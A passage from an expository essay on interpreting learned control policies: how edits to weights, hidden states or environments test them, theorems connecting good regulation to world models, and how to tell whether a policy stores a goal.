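An interpreter can use a modular description to anticipate failures without running a simulation. Someone who knows that Soligo and colleagues' Pong policy relied on the opponent's position can expect it to do worse against an opponent who plays differently, but can't predict how many points it would lose. A modular summary can also be wrong outside the familiar range. For example, the width-detector account of Beer's circle-catching agent was wrong for very wide diamonds.

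### What happens if someone changes a part?

An interpreter can alter a policy's weights, its hidden state or its environment. These are different tests, even when they target the same behaviour.

| What changes | How long the change acts | Example | Another possible reason for the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A module's weights | At every later step | Soligo and colleagues reversed one module's weights, and moves along its axis mostly led to failure | Other parts receive inputs that they never met in training |
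| The hidden state | Once, after which the loop may correct or amplify it | Li and colleagues implanted a settled state, and agents found a good route about five times sooner | The state may partly just stop exploration |
| The environment | For as long as the experimenter maintains it | Beer swapped a circle for a diamond at different times during its fall | Many internal variables change together |

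The cart shows why the duration matters. One extra push of 0.3 makes no lasting difference, because the policy steers the cart back to the centre. The same push at every step, which a small change to an output weight could cause, moves the resting place by 0.21. An interpreter who tried only the single push might conclude that the output was unimportant. When an edit to a hidden state fails, recording the next action as well as the final outcome would show whether the edit had no effect or had one that the loop then corrected.

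Two neurons determine the choice of Fitzpatrick's agent during only part of the trial, so a list that identifies them as the deciding neurons would be wrong for the rest. A dynamical description accounts for this timing more naturally because it includes the state of the other neurons when an experimenter disturbs these two.

A dynamical description alone doesn't show an interpreter where to intervene. Someone who knew only that the Sokoban network's state converges on a plan would have had thousands of numbers to try. Taufeeque and colleagues used the path channels to find which number to raise to make the agent push a particular box right. The modular description was far more useful for a targeted edit, although it was a poor guide to scaling the weights for larger boards.

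Deleting a part can also mislead in ways that neither description makes obvious. For example, disconnecting the latent modules in Ramavarapu and colleagues' spiking networks flooded the action modules. Replacing a part's output with its average would be a less disruptive test, because the rest of the network would still receive roughly what it received in training.

An advantage of changing the environment over editing the hidden state is that the policy reaches its internal states by its own dynamics. But changes to the environment are less precise. Swapping a circle for a diamond changes several sensor readings at once and then alters how the agent moves, which changes the readings again. A sensible order is to alter the environment first, to find when the policy is sensitive, and then to edit the hidden state at those moments to find which part of it matters.

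### Does the policy contain a model of its world?

People disagree about this partly because they use "world model" for many things, from video generators to learned simulators, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes. Three theorems connect successful control with having a model, but "model" means something different in each.

#### The good regulator theorem

The oldest result comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) considered a regulator that responds to a system's state, where the state and the response together determine an outcome. They called regulation successful if the outcomes have the lowest possible entropy, a measure of unpredictability, and proved that the simplest optimal regulator always responds to a given state in the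 same way.

The proof starts with a regulator that, in some state, sometimes causes outcome 1 and sometimes outcome 2. Shifting probability towards whichever outcome is already more common makes the outcomes more predictable, so this regulator isn't optimal. An optimal regulator may still vary between actions that cause the same outcome, but it would do equally well by always choosing the same one. Each state then maps to one response, and Conant and Ashby call a regulator with such a mapping a model of the system.

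The mapping can be trivial. If one button causes the same outcome whatever state the system is in, a regulator that always presses it is optimal and counts as a model. Low entropy also does not mean good control, since a pilot who crashes on every flight has perfectly predictable outcomes. Conant and Ashby acknowledged that some optimal regulators are not models, but called these unnecessarily complex.

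They also treated regulators that respond only to errors as inferior. A cow's brain can generate heat after the blood has cooled, but nerves in the skin let it act before the blood cools. The Watt governor responds only to errors, which is consistent with its failure to keep the engine's speed constant when the load changes.

Later critics of the good regulator theorem mostly object to the original paper's title. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, argues that the definition of a model is so permissive that it covers systems that don't use one. The essay *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* says the title and summary may be the most misleading its author has seen on a mathematics paper. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends the proof to outcomes that depend partly on chance. A dynamicist can accept all this mathematics, because responding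 to each state in a definite way doesn't require an internal stand-in for anything.

#### Beliefs that an observer can attribute

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, start from the closed loop. The agent has a state x and the environment a state y. An observer chooses a good set G of pairs (x, y), such as all the pairs in which a room is between 19 and 21 degrees. The agent is a good regulator if there is a non-empty set R inside G that the joint system never leaves once it is in it. The observer can then define

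ψ(x) = all states y for which (x, y) is in R,

and interpret the agent in state x as believing that the environment is in one of these states.

This interpretation makes sense only if the agent's beliefs change sensibly. Virgo and colleagues require each new belief to include every state the environment could now be in, given the previous belief, the action taken and the sensor reading that followed. The new belief can include other states too, since the agent may forget. They prove that ψ meets this requirement exactly when the joint system never leaves R. Because R lies inside G, the agent also always believes that its goal is satisfied.

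Li and colleagues' maze policies suggest that an observer can attribute beliefs to a policy based on a purely dynamical finding. Once the joint system of policy and maze settles into a limit cycle, it never leaves that cycle. If each hidden state on the cycle occurs at only one place in the maze, an observer can interpret that hidden state as certainty about where the agent is. This fits Virgo and colleagues' description of models and dynamical coupling as two sides of the same coin.

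The beliefs can also be trivial. A doorstop has one state, so its "belief" never changes, however complicated the building is. A detective's beliefs would change with the evidence. Virgo and colleagues suggest that many artificial agents, such as Beer's circle-catcher, lie between these extremes. This is how they explain apparent counterexamples to the idea that control requires a model.

The theorem shows what an observer may attribute to an agent, but this constrains the agent's mechanism very little. The thermostat in the first section keeps the room between 19 and 21 degrees whether it is 10 degrees outdoors or 0, so an observer can attribute to it an accurate model of either climate, although nothing inside the thermostat differs. The definition of success is also permissive. R need contain only one run that stays in the good set, so a policy that fails from almost every start could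 still qualify. The theorem applies to deterministic systems in discrete time, and the dynamicist still has to explain how the agent stays in R.

#### Reading a model from choices

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) reaches a stronger conclusion about a narrower class of agents. The environment has finitely many states, all visible to the agent, which can get from any state to any other. The probabilities of moving between states don't change. The agent accepts goals as instructions, including sequences of up to n subgoals and choices between such sequences. For every goal of this kind, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

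Under these conditions, the agent's choices reveal the environment's probabilities. Suppose that pushing a stiff door opens it 70 per cent of the time. An interpreter lets the agent turn left first, and succeed if the door opens at most k times in 100 pushes, or turn right first, and succeed if it opens more than k times. The agent should turn right when k is small and left when k is large. A good agent switches near k = 70, so the interpreter can estimate the probability without looking inside the agent.

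If P is the true probability of a transition, the error in the estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

With P = 0.7, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.07. For an event with a probability of 0.001, it is about 0.005, five times the probability. An agent can therefore meet the conditions and contain almost no information about a rare accident, which may be what a safety check needs to cover. Richens and colleagues also prove that nothing can be recovered from an agent that is good only at goals for the next step.

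The method was tested in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The trained agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's main assumption. Even so, the average error in the recovered probabilities was low, and it shrank as the agents managed longer goals.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, argue that this unevenness is unavoidable. They prove that any agent in a broad class that isn't perfect must, for some long enough goal, fall below any fixed standard. Their alternative checks one transition at a time, with an error of at most

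1/(2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P)/(1 − 2δ).

For the door, this is about 0.03 instead of 0.07. The second term doesn't shrink as n grows, so the earlier bound is better for very long goals. The algorithm also takes the true probability as an input, so an interpreter can use it to certify that an agent's choices fit a known fact about the environment, but not to learn an unknown one.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random and can't see the whole state. Cifuentes points out that because the goals have no deadline, an agent can achieve them as well as possible by wandering at random after its first move. All its knowledge of the environment then shows in that one move. The result fails if the goals concern what the agent observes instead of the true state, and it might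 also fail if the goals had deadlines.

Richens and colleagues take their theorem to show that there is no "model-free path" to general agents, contrary to Brooks's slogan that the world is its own best model. They are right that an agent can't be this flexible without information about how its world behaves. But they also say the theorem doesn't show that the agent uses a model, for example to plan. An enormous table listing the right action for every history and every goal would satisfy the theorem without simulating anything. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) similarly objects that requiring world models for reasoning conflates the information a system has with the computation it performs.

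A dynamicist can therefore accept this theorem too and still ask how the information affects the agent's behaviour from moment to moment. The theorem also doesn't identify which part of the agent holds the information, which is a practical difficulty with language models acting in a loop. According to *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026), such agents have partial components of a world model spread across prompts, weights, stored documents, tools and the controlling program. If a model recovered from the whole agent's choices were wrong, it wouldn't show which of these to correct.

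Showing that a policy uses a model requires an intervention. In the Sokoban network, plan-extension kernels encode where a pushed box goes, and making the values on wall squares positive produced a plan through the wall. The policy therefore relies on a model of a small part of the world, whose location in the network is known. Richens and colleagues warn that such tests risk circularity, since expecting sensible behaviour after an edit assumes a causal world model. The risk is real if an interpreter assumes the result, but the edit could have produced disorder or no change.

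Even a perfect model recovered from an agent's choices does not guarantee that the agent will cope with a new environment. Richens and colleagues observe that following new goals in a familiar environment requires strictly less knowledge than adapting to a changed one. An agent could know exactly how often two things change together, and pursue any goal involving them, without knowing which causes the other. If an engineer then altered one of them directly, the agent could have wrong expectations about the other.

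### Where is the goal?

A flow map can show that a policy keeps returning to one state, but an interpreter needs other evidence to tell whether that state is the policy's own goal. In Nasir and Zenati's analysis of the lander, the landing pad is one attractor among several, and only the designer's intention makes it the goal and the others traps. Virgo and colleagues say explicitly that the good set comes from the observer.

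Consider two robots in a corridor 4 metres long. Both start from a distance s from the left-hand wall. The first stores the number 2 and at each step moves

0.5(2 − s).

The second stores no position. It measures its distance from each wall and moves by a quarter of the difference, which is

0.25((4 − s) − s) = 0.5(2 − s).

The two robots move identically from every starting point, and both come to rest in the middle. Pushing them doesn't distinguish them, because they recover in the same way. A draught that moves them 0.2 metres to the right per step doesn't distinguish them either, because both then settle at 2.4 metres. The draught also shows that a policy can store a goal and still consistently settle somewhere else.

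Moving the right-hand wall out to 6 metres does separate the two robots, because the first still rests at 2 metres and the second now rests at 3. Changing the number inside the first robot from 2 to 3 sends it to 3 metres in either corridor. Multiplying the second robot's right-hand sensor reading by 1.5 also moves its resting place, but to 2.4 metres in the short corridor and 3.6 in the long one. So finding a number that moves the resting place doesn't establish that the policy stores a goal in that number. The evidence is stronger if the same edit leads to the same new destination in different environments, from different starts and by different movements, without damaging the policy's other abilities.

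Few of the policies studied so far have been tested by changing their internal representation of a target and checking whether their behavior changes to match. In Ger and Barak's task, the network receives the mass's position relative to the target, so the target is always at zero and no part of the network needs to store it. The Sokoban network has channels that mark the targets, and its kernels start paths from them. An experimenter could add a target's usual pattern to an empty square and see whether the agent pushes a box there. The network receives the board again at every step, so the experimenter would have to maintain the change or the network might correct it. For the maze policies, an experimenter could implant the hidden state that an agent reaches when the goal is in a different corner. If the agent went to that corner first, from several starting squares, its hidden state would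 hold a destination and not just a tendency to turn left.

The conversations in which two copies of Claude Opus 4 drifted towards spiritual themes are a harder case. Copies that could end the conversation typically did so before reaching those themes. This is weak evidence against a stored aim of reaching them, because a system with that aim would probably have continued.

Which description is correct affects what a safety check has to cover. If a goal is stored in one place, an engineer may be able to read and change it, and should expect the policy to pursue it in unfamiliar environments, perhaps by unfamiliar means. If the goal exists only as the state the loop settles into, there may be nothing to read. The engineer has to recalculate that state for each new environment, and removing it may require changing several weights or the environment itself.

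A policy can also fit both descriptions. The one-unit network from the first section could store a bit that determines whether a robot goes to the left or right end of a corridor. The bit is a stored goal, because flipping it sends the robot to the other end. It is also an attractor, so the network would undo a small edit within a few steps, and an interpreter who tried only small edits would wrongly conclude that the goal was stored elsewhere.
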